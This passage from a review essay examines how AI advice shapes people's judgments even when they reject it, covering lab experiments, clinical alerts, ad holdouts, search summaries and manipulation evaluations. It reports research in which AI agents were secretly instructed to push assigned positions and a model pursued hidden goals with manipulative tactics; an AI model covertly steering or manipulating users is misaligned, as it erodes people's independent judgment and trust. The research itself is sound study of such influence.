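| AI answer displayed, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Showing people the AI's answer nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses, even when a wrong answer cost money. It also made people less accurate, so some who would have answered correctly by themselves must have answered incorrectly after seeing the AI's answer.

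These figures combine two kinds of influence. Suppose the AI answers "green" to the turtle question. Someone who would have said "I don't know" might copy that answer, which is uptake. Or she might think green is too obvious, reject it and guess blue. She hasn't followed the advice, but it has still led her to guess instead of saying she doesn't know.

Because the advice was wrong, people who answered correctly or said "I don't know" could not have been copying it. So at least 8% of responses in the group with no money at stake, and 21% in the group with money at stake, did not follow the AI. The wrong answers could be copies or people's own mistakes. Copying alone could explain the whole fall in "I don't know" responses from 35% to 1%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that displayed answers suppress "I don't know", but not that they do so among people who reject them.

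The researchers could learn a little more by counting answers that differ from the AI's. If these were more common when the AI's answer was displayed, some people must have rejected it and guessed instead of saying "I don't know". If they were less common, the result would be inconclusive, because copying the AI also replaces answers that people would have given by themselves. A better test would be to tell people that the displayed answer is wrong, as Kelley and Lindsay did with their list of general knowledge answers, and check whether they still say "I don't know" less often than when no answer is displayed.

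One of the experiments also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Low confidence in "I don't know" responses could explain only a small part of this gap. People without AI gave that response to 17% of the questions in that experiment, so even if they rated their confidence in those responses at zero, their confidence in their other answers would average only about 36.

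So confidence rose when AI gave an answer to people who mostly had none, and fell when an apparent AI estimate contradicted a prediction people had just made. An advice tool will often do both, so the two effects could cancel out if a developer averaged confidence over all its users.

All six questions were about films, and the AI was almost always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when AI advice is usually right. With advice that is usually right, answering more often might be an improvement.

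### Later judgments made without the AI's answer

The experiments so far measured people's responses to the question that the AI had just answered. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, also tested whether AI advice changes how people judge the next case. Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether it was, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad and half more happy, but the AI classified about 65% of all sets as more sad because it had learned from slightly biased human answers and amplified the bias.

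Participants first judged 150 sets alone. For each of the next 300, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. When the AI disagreed, they switched 32.7% of the time, so measured by uptake, they rejected the AI about twice as often as they followed it. Yet their first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's answer for that set, drifted towards the AI's bias. They classified 49.9% of the sets as more sad when working alone, 50.7% in the first block with the AI and 61.4% in the last.

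The AI must have changed how participants judged new faces, because they couldn't have copied answers they had not yet seen. It is less clear that the answers they rejected contributed to this change. Each participant followed the AI on some sets and not on others, and may have learned only from the sets where they followed it or agreed with it.

Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with answers from other people in place of the AI's, and with misleading labels on both kinds of answer. Each group had 50 participants.

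| Where the answers came from | What participants believed | Switched when it disagreed | Own first answers "more sad", first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| Humans | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| Humans | Human | 11.3% | No significant drift |

The switch rate poorly predicted how far people's first answers drifted. Participants who believed that human answers came from an AI switched almost as often as those who actually received AI answers, but their first answers drifted only about half as far. Participants who mistook the AI for a human switched half as often as those who mistook humans for an AI, yet the two groups drifted by similar amounts. The switch rate seems to depend mainly on whether people think the answers come from an AI or a human, while drift seems to depend on both that belief and how consistently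 biased the answers are.

In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, then decided how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate before seeing it, so they had no specific answer to accept or reject. One algorithm overestimated by 25 points on average. People's own estimates were 0.6 points too high when they worked alone and 2.7 points too high when they worked with this algorithm. This increase was small, about 8% of the algorithm's bias. A follow-up with 50 people who used only the biased algorithm reproduced the effect. Their bias averaged 5 points and grew as they continued. When people worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

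The experiment closest to pure exposure used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. When the researchers asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed White men. They then asked 100 people to pick the most likely financial manager from photographs of six people of different races and genders. Participants did this before and after seeing either the AI's pictures or abstract patterns. They became significantly more likely to choose White men after seeing the AI's pictures, but not after seeing the patterns.

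Participants only viewed the pictures or a neutral placebo, so uptake can't explain the result. But they had no particular reason to reject the pictures, and someone who noticed that the pictures were unrepresentative might have reacted differently. These experiments also measured judgments within the same session, so they don't show whether the bias lasts.

### Estimates and diagnoses by medical experts

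In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. They judged half of the images in each round under a ten-second countdown. The AI's estimates came from a working model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

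The researchers used regression to calculate the weights of each expert's earlier estimate and the AI's estimate in the final estimates. The weights were 0.55 for the expert's estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. The AI's weight was higher under time pressure (0.48, against 0.50 for the expert's) than without it (0.41, against 0.57).

The experiment had no second round without AI for comparison. Suppose the true figure is 50% and an expert's first estimate is 40%. If she made a second estimate two weeks later without help, it would probably be closer to 50%, because part of the original gap was random error. If the AI's estimate is also near 50%, she will appear to have moved towards it. This could also explain some of the effect of time pressure, because hurried first estimates contain more random error. It probably doesn't explain all of the AI's apparent influence, since experts also moved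 towards the AI's estimate, though less strongly, when it was less accurate than their own.

Clinical decisions often depend on whether an estimate is above or below a threshold. The experimenters used 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. Experts switched to the AI's side of this threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments, correcting an error in 29 and introducing one in the other 38. A hospital that recorded only which side experts chose would miss changes that didn't cross the threshold, such as an expert moving from 60% to 50% after seeing an AI estimate of 40%, and would conclude that the AI rarely changed anything.

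The researchers also used a version of weight of advice that can't be negative. It divides the distance an expert moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. Suppose an expert first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and lowers her own to 30%. Ordinary weight of advice is −10/20, or −0.5. The alternative is 10/(10 + 30), or 0.25, so a move away from the AI counts as moderate reliance on it. The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, but some of that apparent reliance could come from experts who moved away from the AI's estimate.

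Even so, the AI helped overall. The experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. More experienced experts relied less on the AI's estimates.

In *When you work with intelligent machines*, Bihorac (2026) discusses two experiments on diagnosis that deliberately included bad AI advice. Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers, and then six written cases with an AI they could consult. For half of the physicians, three of the AI's suggestions contained planted errors. Those physicians averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for the others. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) had 457 US clinicians diagnose acute respiratory failure. Predictions from a systematically biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with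 working without help.

The difference between Qazi's two groups resembles an intention-to-treat effect because it includes physicians who may have ignored or rejected the bad suggestions. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested a motor neurone disease and cited a test result that the physicians had never received. A physician who rejected the diagnosis might still have wondered about the test. The average score can't distinguish her from a colleague who accepted the wrong diagnosis.

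### Felt influence and measured influence

People's own reports of how much AI influenced them are not a reliable substitute for these measurements. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with moving dots, participants reported more influence from the accurate algorithm than from the biased one. But on a standardised scale, the biased algorithm increased their bias as much as the accurate one increased their accuracy.

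*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied the AI summaries that Amazon displays above customer reviews. Its 278 participants saw four products, including a camera and a dog leash. They rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. The researchers rewrote each summary into a positive and a negative version with the same structure, changing "easy to set up" to "hard to set up", for example.

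On average, an AI summary moved participants' attitudes 0.64 points toward its own position on a five-point scale. Yet participants consistently ranked customer reviews as more helpful, and one explained, "I listen to people over AI." In about 28% of cases, participants ranked the reviews higher even though the summary had moved their rating more. The opposite mistake occurred in about 5% of cases.

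People who discount AI can therefore still be influenced by it. But these percentages probably overstate how unaware they are of this influence, because people can find a source helpful even if it doesn't change their rating. Suppose a shopper lowers her rating by two points after reading a negative summary, then reads reviews that confirm it. The reviews don't change her rating further, but she could reasonably call them more helpful because they persuaded her that the summary was right.

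Participants had some insight into what had influenced them. Sources they ranked as more helpful tended to have moved their ratings more, but the correlations were about 0.22 to 0.25, far too weak for a developer to replace a measurement with a survey question. About half of the summaries left the participant's rating unchanged.

### Choices on which experts can reasonably differ

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin that measured AI's influence on decisions with no single right answer. Fifty data analysts used Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They estimated how much the programme raised productivity, then recommended either extending it to every farm or ending it.

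The analysis involved four decisions, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*. For example, an analyst could measure productivity per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, and weight farms equally or by how much they produced. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make an honest case for that option. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent was also told to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

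Across the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86% against 14%). A coin toss determined which option the agent favoured, so the effect is causal and prior agreement with the agent can't explain it.

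About 28 of the 200 decisions (14%) went against the lean. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, 72% of the decisions would have changed had the coin landed the other way, and 28% would have been the same under either lean. Half of that 28% happened to match the lean, and the other half went against it. On this assumption, the lean had no effect on which option analysts chose in the 14% of decisions that went against it.

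The AI's lean could still have affected the confidence, reasons or checks of people who decided against it. The published results don't report these outcomes separately for decisions that went against the lean. Even if they did, a comparison across the two leans would be subject to post-treatment selection, because the lean may affect which decisions go against it.

More useful evidence comes from analysts who took a side before the agent revealed its own, because the agent's view can't have affected which analysts were in this group. KIberblick reports that they switched sides 60% of the time when the agent then disagreed. This was 53 points more than when it agreed, which implies that about 7% switched after agreement. But the agent gave its view first on 77% of decisions, so the 60% probably rests on about two dozen cases. The analysts who kept their side in the other 40% of disagreements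 are the trial's clearest rejecters, and what else changed for them is unknown.

The final recommendation shows how an agent can influence someone who declines its advice. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), so looking only at whether they accepted the agent's recommendation would give weak evidence of influence. Yet the agent's leans on the analytical decisions helped determine what the data appeared to show. In an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned leans correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst could therefore reject the agent's recommendation and still base her own on an estimate that the agent had shaped.

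Analysts' accounts of their work rarely revealed this. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. These figures call for some caution because analysts might have thought of some of the arguments anyway, although that makes the near-verbatim repetition harder to explain. The request to justify their choices also didn't ask them where their ideas came from.

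The 86% excludes 11 people who did the analysis without using the agent. They were probably left out because people who never consult the agent don't learn what it favours, so their choices can't be used to measure the effect of its lean. Excluding them doesn't bias the comparison between leans, because the agent's lean can't affect whether people use it before they have seen it. But the 86% applies to people who work with an agent, not to analysts in general.

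The excluded analyses could have shown what people choose without AI, but there were only 11, too few for a good estimate. Comparing them with the rest suggests that the agent was useful. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

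The trial used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. More importantly, they instructed the agent to take a side, which an ordinary agent might do less forcefully. Even without an assigned lean, the agent wasn't neutral and chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so many teams using the same model could reach the same conclusion and mistake this for independent agreement.

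### Does answering first reduce the pull?

A common recommendation is that people form their own view before they see the AI's. Older research on human advice supports this. In Koehler and Beauregard's experiment, students who guessed a date before seeing an adviser's guess ended up further from the adviser's guess than students who saw it first.

Anthropic's trial is consistent with the idea that taking a side first gives some protection against an agent's influence. Among analysts who had already taken a side, the agent's lean changed the share choosing that side by 53 points, compared with 72 points across all decisions. But 53 points is still a very large effect, and the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to take a side first. Analysts who did so probably already had stronger opinions, which would also have made them harder to move. KIberblick reports that the researchers suggest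 agents could ask for the user's assessment first or present the best argument for each option, but the trial did not test either idea.

Answering first seems to help less when people have little to base their answer on. Wang and colleagues' participants all rated the product before seeing an AI summary. The summary moved their attitude by about 0.89 points when they had read only the product description, but by only 0.39 when they had also read customer reviews. A negative summary that came before the reviews lowered the average rating by about 1.5 points. Customer reviews had about the same influence whether they came before or after the summary. This suggests that shoppers would benefit more from reading some reviews first than from just committing to an opinion.

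Asking people for their own answer before showing them AI advice also doesn't prevent influence from building up over many cases. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, participants always answered first, yet their first answers still became more biased. By the last block, those answers were partly shaped by the AI answers they had already seen. A system that uses this method would record all first answers as unaided, although only the earliest would be free of the AI's influence.

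Soleimanof and Neufeld's results suggest that people who answer before seeing AI advice may also keep their answer but lose confidence in it. A design could therefore preserve people's choices but leave them less willing to act on those choices.

Reducing an AI's influence does not always improve decisions. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which doctors and ChatGPT together produced better diagnoses than either did alone, but only when ChatGPT gave the first diagnosis and the doctor gave a second opinion. When the doctor went first, the results were worse than ChatGPT's alone. If an AI is more accurate than its users, asking them to commit to an answer first may keep them from correcting their mistakes.

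## Evidence from deployed systems

In the experiments so far, researchers recruited people and gave them a task. Outside the laboratory, people read AI outputs because they want an answer or because software shows them one, and they decline those outputs for their own reasons. Evidence from these settings is more realistic, but much of it lacks a control group. Some of the most useful studies come from advertising and hospitals, where researchers have withheld messages at random and most people decline the messages they see.

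### Usage logs

A chatbot's log holds whole conversations, including any objections the user types, while an acceptance log holds little more than keystrokes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. The rate of severe potential was about 1 in 2,100 for handing moral judgments over to the AI and 1 in 6,000 for handing over personal decisions or actions.

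These rates cover conversations that could have influenced someone, whether or not they did. Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs of actual influence, such as a user regretting sending a message the AI drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures lower bounds because they could see only one conversation at a time, and someone who acts on bad advice may never return to it to complain.

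The method would miss most influence on people who reject an answer. Suppose a user asks whether her partner is manipulative, reads that he is, types "that's not fair to him" and closes the window. Over the next week, she starts to see him differently. A classifier might flag the AI's answer as risky, but the only evidence of her view would be her objection. The scale for treating the AI as an authority includes disagreeing freely in its description of the lowest rating, so her objection would probably count as a healthy sign. If she had closed the window without replying, there would be no evidence of her view.

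A log can't show what users would have believed without the AI, even when they state their beliefs. One sign of influence was a user writing something like "you've opened my eyes". But the AI most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought, so some users might have become just as convinced without it.

The classifiers are also less precise than their agreement with human raters may suggest. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level unless the human chose "severe". The classifiers may still be good enough for deciding where to run an experiment. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.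 Anthropic suggests user interviews, analysis across sessions and randomised trials as next steps.

Search logs contain less about what people think. Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries that appear among its search results, reach more than 2 billion people, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing data from a panel of users, who clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The study counted a session as over when someone left the browser for five seconds or more. Someone who believed the summary and someone who thought it was nonsense would look the same in these data if both then closed the browser.

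### Advertisements that people never click

Online advertisers have long used the click-through rate much as software companies use the acceptance rate. In *Does Retail Advertising Work?*, Lewis and Reiley tested how much of the effect of ads this rate misses. In 2007, they matched about 1.6 million customers of a large US retailer to their Yahoo accounts and randomly assigned 81% of them to a group that could see the retailer's Yahoo ads. The other 19% saw none. The retailer then supplied data on each customer's purchases, online and in its shops, in disguised units called R$.

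Over three weeks, the ads raised purchases by an estimated R$0.166 per person who saw them. Lewis and Reiley divided this effect between people who clicked on an ad and people who didn't.

| People who saw the ads | Share of people | Added purchases per person | Share of added purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked at least once | 7.2% | R$0.508 | 22% |
| Never clicked | 92.8% | R$0.139 | 78% |

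The ads had a larger effect per person on those who clicked, but so few people clicked that they accounted for less than a quarter of the total effect. About 93% of the added sales took place in shops, where click logs could not have recorded them. In the week after the campaign ended, the effect was about as large as in an average week of the campaign.

The 78% figure does not come from random assignment alone. The two assigned groups differed by only R$0.05 over the first two weeks, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.16) because purchases vary enormously from person to person. For a more precise estimate, Lewis and Reiley compared how each person's purchases changed after the campaign began, and combined the control group with people in the treatment group who did not see an ad. They also split people by whether they clicked, which is post-treatment selection. People may click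 because they are already about to buy something, which would exaggerate the effect on clickers and understate the effect on non-clickers.

A rough calculation supports the conclusion that the ads also influenced people who didn't click. If the ads had influenced only people who clicked, each of them would have had to spend about R$2.31 more to produce the whole effect. That is nearly as much as the R$2.64 that the average person who saw the ads spent in total over those three weeks.

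### Finding out who would have seen the message

About 36% of Yahoo's treatment group never saw an ad, usually because they didn't visit the pages where the ads ran. Including them makes the estimate noisier, but removing them from only one group would bias it. When Lewis and Reiley compared people in the treatment group who saw ads with those who didn't, the ads appeared to reduce purchases by R$0.23, because heavy Yahoo users bought less from this retailer anyway. To avoid this bias, they needed to remove the same kind of people from the control group, but they couldn't tell who in that group would have seen the ads.

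One solution is to show the control group an unrelated ad, such as one for a charity, whenever the retailer's ad would have appeared. Johnson, Lewis and Reiley (2017) used control ads in a later Yahoo experiment with 3 million people and found that the retailer's ads increased sales by 3.6%. But charity ads cost money, and the method fails when an algorithm chooses who sees each ad, because an algorithm that targets likely clickers will show a charity ad to different people than a shoe ad.

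Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016), in *Ghost Ads*, proposed recording when people in the control group would have seen an ad, without showing them a substitute. Advertising platforms choose which ad to display by automatic auction. For the control group, the platform also runs a simulated auction that includes the ad under test. If that ad wins, the platform logs a "ghost ad" and displays whatever it would have shown otherwise. Researchers can then compare people who saw the ad with people in the control group who would have seen it. In a variant for platforms that don't fully control which ads appear, the simulation runs for both groups so that it selects people the same way in each.

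A writing assistant could do something similar by generating a suggestion for a control user and logging it without displaying it. Only the first suggestion would be strictly comparable, because a displayed suggestion can change what the writer types next and therefore what the assistant suggests. The method identifies control users who would have seen a suggestion, but it can't tell which of them would have declined it.

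The comparison between ads and AI outputs fails because people can ignore an ad's link without rejecting its message. Someone who ignores a banner and then buys from the retailer has still done what the ad was meant to encourage. The Yahoo experiment is therefore good evidence that counting clicks can miss most of a message's influence, but little evidence about people who consider a message and decide against it. The ads also went to existing customers, who may have needed only a reminder that the shop existed, whereas an AI's argument about the death penalty would have to change what someone thinks.

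### Clinical alerts that doctors override

Hospital software interrupts doctors with warnings, such as possible drug interactions, which they can override. Overriding a warning is closer to rejecting an AI suggestion, although most of these alerts follow fixed rules. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates for drug-interaction alerts of 49% to 96% across different healthcare systems. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which covered primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68% of those overrides appropriate.

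Doctors who override a drug interaction alert and keep the prescription may still follow other advice in the alert. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* examined a hospital where doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. In 33% of these overrides, doctors said they would monitor the patient for the interaction, as the alert recommended. In another 27%, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended.

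*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports a similar pattern for an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those cases, they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or discuss it with the patient.

Doctors chose these stated intentions from a list to dismiss a pop-up alert. Some may have picked whichever reason was quickest, and others may have already planned to monitor the patient when the alert appeared. To find out whether alerts change care, researchers need to compare these patients with similar patients whose doctors saw no alert.

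Hospital software can identify those patients because it can decide that an alert is due without displaying it. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* did this for hospital patients with acute kidney injury who were taking drugs that might need reconsidering. The software randomly assigned each patient to one of two groups. In one, it showed a pop-up when a clinician opened the page for ordering drugs. In the other, it only logged a silent alert, which works like a ghost ad.

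*A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* tested alerts that prompted clinicians to complete patients' problem lists, the part of a medical record that lists their conditions. It randomised clinicians instead of patients. If patients were randomised, a doctor who saw an alert about one patient might remember it when treating another in the control group, which would make the trial underestimate the effect. Assigning each doctor to one group avoids this, unless doctors talk to each other about the alerts.

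Besides acceptance, researchers in the problem-list trial compared the quality of care at one site, including whether patients with coronary artery disease had a cholesterol test. A doctor might dismiss the alert because she is busy, leaving the problem list incomplete, but still order the test. The quality comparison would include that test, while the acceptance rate would show only that she dismissed the alert.

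Neither design isolates care after an override, because a doctor whose alert was hidden had nothing to override. Comparing overridden alerts with all hidden ones would reintroduce post-treatment selection, since doctors probably override most often when the patient seems to be at low risk. But at an override rate of 92%, the bounds described earlier would be fairly narrow. A high override rate, which hospitals usually treat as a sign of failure, would therefore make such a trial more informative about doctors who override alerts.

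Trial quality is also a problem. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that only two of 13 randomised trials concealed upcoming assignments from the people enrolling participants.

### Risk scores in court

Judges in parts of the United States receive a score called the Public Safety Assessment when they decide whether to release someone who has been arrested. It estimates risks such as the person missing a court date or committing a new crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge received the score. In preliminary data, providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what arrested people did afterwards.

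The small average effect may hide shifts in opposite directions. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that decisions became more lenient for women and stricter for men whom the score classed as risky.

The study compared cases by random assignment, rather than by whether the decision followed the score, and used principal stratification to group them by how the arrested person would behave under each possible decision. This avoids post-treatment selection, but it addresses which people the score helps judges to release or detain. It doesn't reveal whether a judge who disagreed with a score was still influenced by it.

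Court data have one advantage over data on clinical alerts. Officials can calculate a score for every case, so researchers can count how often judges depart from scores they never saw. If judges with the score depart from it in 30% of cases and judges without it do so in 32%, nearly all of the 70% agreement would have happened without the score. But the cases in the 30% are still a selected group, and in some of them the judge may have moved part of the way towards the score, for example by setting a lower bail.

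*Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial of the same assessment in Utah to compare decisions by judges alone, by judges with the score and by the score alone. It also notes that a low-risk defendant may remain in jail because of other charges or a need for detoxification, so jail records don't necessarily show that a judge rejected the score.

### AI feedback that peer reviewers did not act on

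*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI feedback on peer reviews at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. The trial randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for possible feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, an AI system could post private comments, such as a request to make a vague criticism more specific. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the comments. The researchers who had submitted the paper under review never saw the comments, but they later responded to the review, and the reviewer could reply.

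Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group, who received none. The table gives average lengths in words.

| Reviews | Growth of the review | Authors' response | Reviewer's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not selected for feedback | 7.0 | 807 | 110 |
| Selected for feedback | 21.0 | 855 | 116 |
| Received feedback, not updated | 2.1 | 840 | 115 |
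| Received feedback, updated | 80.3 | 896 | 129 |

The difference between the first two rows is an intention-to-treat effect. Selection for feedback made reviews 14 words longer and the reviewers' later replies 6 words longer, but it had no significant effect on the average change in scores or on whether the conference accepted the paper.

Reviewers who didn't update their reviews also wrote longer replies than the control group, by 5 words. Without feedback, their replies might have been shorter than the control group's, because reviewers who submitted early were more likely to update, and the researchers suspect that early submitters were more engaged to begin with. The size of the overall increase also suggests that the effect went beyond those who updated. They made up about 22% of the selected group, so if they alone had caused the 6-word increase, feedback must have added about 27 words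 to their replies on average. Without it, they would have written about 102 words, fewer than the control group's average.

However, the authors' responses cast doubt on this interpretation. They were 33 words longer for reviews that received feedback but stayed the same than for control reviews. Authors hadn't seen the feedback, and these reviews were essentially unchanged, so improvements to them can't explain the difference. Authors may have written more to every reviewer when other reviews of the same paper had improved. Or the reviews that received feedback may have been different to begin with, because the bottom two rows exclude the roughly 16% of selected reviews that received no feedback, mostly because they were already good enough. Longer responses from authors may then have drawn longer replies from reviewers. The trial therefore doesn't establish whether reading the feedback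 affected reviewers who didn't revise.

The existing data could provide a better test. For a third of the papers, the researchers randomly chose half of the reviews to receive feedback, so selected and unselected reviewers were dealing with the same authors. Within those papers, the researchers could compare selected and unselected reviewers who submitted close to the deadline, since late submitters were less likely to update their reviews. Grouping reviewers by submission time would not bias the comparison, because they submitted before any feedback was given.

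### Withholding AI search summaries

The closest thing to a published holdout of AI Overviews is a study from outside Google. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a random group of 374, the extension removed AI Overviews from Google's results and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. A third group used Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many dropped out or bypassed the extension that Agarwal and Sen treat that group's results as exploratory.

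The extension recorded when an AI Overview would have appeared, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of searches in both groups, much as with ghost ads. When Google produced an AI Overview, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't. Those who could see it clicked on no ordinary results in 72% of these searches, compared with 54% in the other group. On searches that didn't produce an AI Overview, the groups behaved alike, as expected. More than 95% of participants in the two groups noticed no change to the search page or were unsure whether there had been one. Agarwal and Sen report slightly larger effects in a later article, including 39.8% fewer clicks when an AI Overview appeared.

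This comparison includes people who dismissed the summary or scrolled past it, but the reported outcomes are clicks, time on websites and satisfaction with search. If a person disagreed with a summary and clicked through to check it, her click would be counted like any other, even if the summary had changed what she was looking for.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates how the introduction of AI Overviews in the United States affected visits to Wikipedia. This is the effect of making AI Overviews a normal part of search, not of showing one to a particular person. Because AI Overviews were not randomly assigned, the estimate depends on nothing else having changed Wikipedia's traffic in a similar way at the same time.

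None of these studies of AI Overviews in everyday use measures what people believe. Beliefs probably do shift, since *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that summaries on mock search pages changed people's attitudes, but nobody can infer the size of the effect in daily life from clicks. Measuring beliefs directly would also be difficult because Agarwal and Sen's participants searched for whatever they liked. A survey question about vaccines might be relevant to only a handful of the 770 people in the two main groups. Researchers would need a much larger holdout, or questions that matched each person's searches, including those of people for whom the extension had hidden the answer.

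## What developers and regulators test now

AI developers also run experiments to test whether their models can manipulate people, and European law prohibits some manipulative systems. Four features largely determine whether such a test could detect an effect on people who decline what an AI offers: a control group that sees no AI output, measurements of belief before and after, analysis of everyone who was exposed, and suggestions that nobody asked for.

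In the largest test, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a decision with a model that was secretly arguing for one side. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured belief shifts in conversations about everyday advice and introduced the Puppet framework and dataset. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the influence of chatbots with that of organised public discussion. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models will try to persuade people of harmful claims.

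| Test | Group with no AI output on the topic? | Beliefs measured before and after? | Everyone exposed analysed? | Unsolicited suggestions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Yes, but it read one-sided cards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shen and colleagues | No | Yes, with confidence | Yes | No |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Yes, it chatted about travel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kowal and colleagues | No human listeners | No | Not applicable | No |

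The last column is the same for all four tests because each is a conversation about an assigned or chosen topic. Someone who has agreed to discuss a policy with a chatbot may read its arguments more carefully than a writer reads an autocomplete suggestion, so the results don't apply directly to writing assistants.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants first used a scale from 0 to 100 to answer a question, such as whether police should use live facial recognition or how they would divide $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one.

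About a third of participants then read static information cards. The others exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. The researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative tactics on half of this group, and not to deceive the other half or invent information. Afterwards, all participants gave their opinion again.

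Finally, participants made choices about money. In the policy experiments, they could donate part of a guaranteed bonus ($3 in the United States) to a campaign group that shared their final view. In the finance experiments, they could stake an extra bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen, and in the health experiments, they could give up bonus money for a trial of the supplement they preferred. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards, but participants believed real money was at stake when they chose.

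The percentages below come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially opposed the side that the cards or the model supported.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
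| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI changed more minds than the cards did in policy and finance. In health, it did so only when the researchers told it to manipulate. The difference in staked bonuses was statistically significant, but the differences in donations and supplement trials were not.

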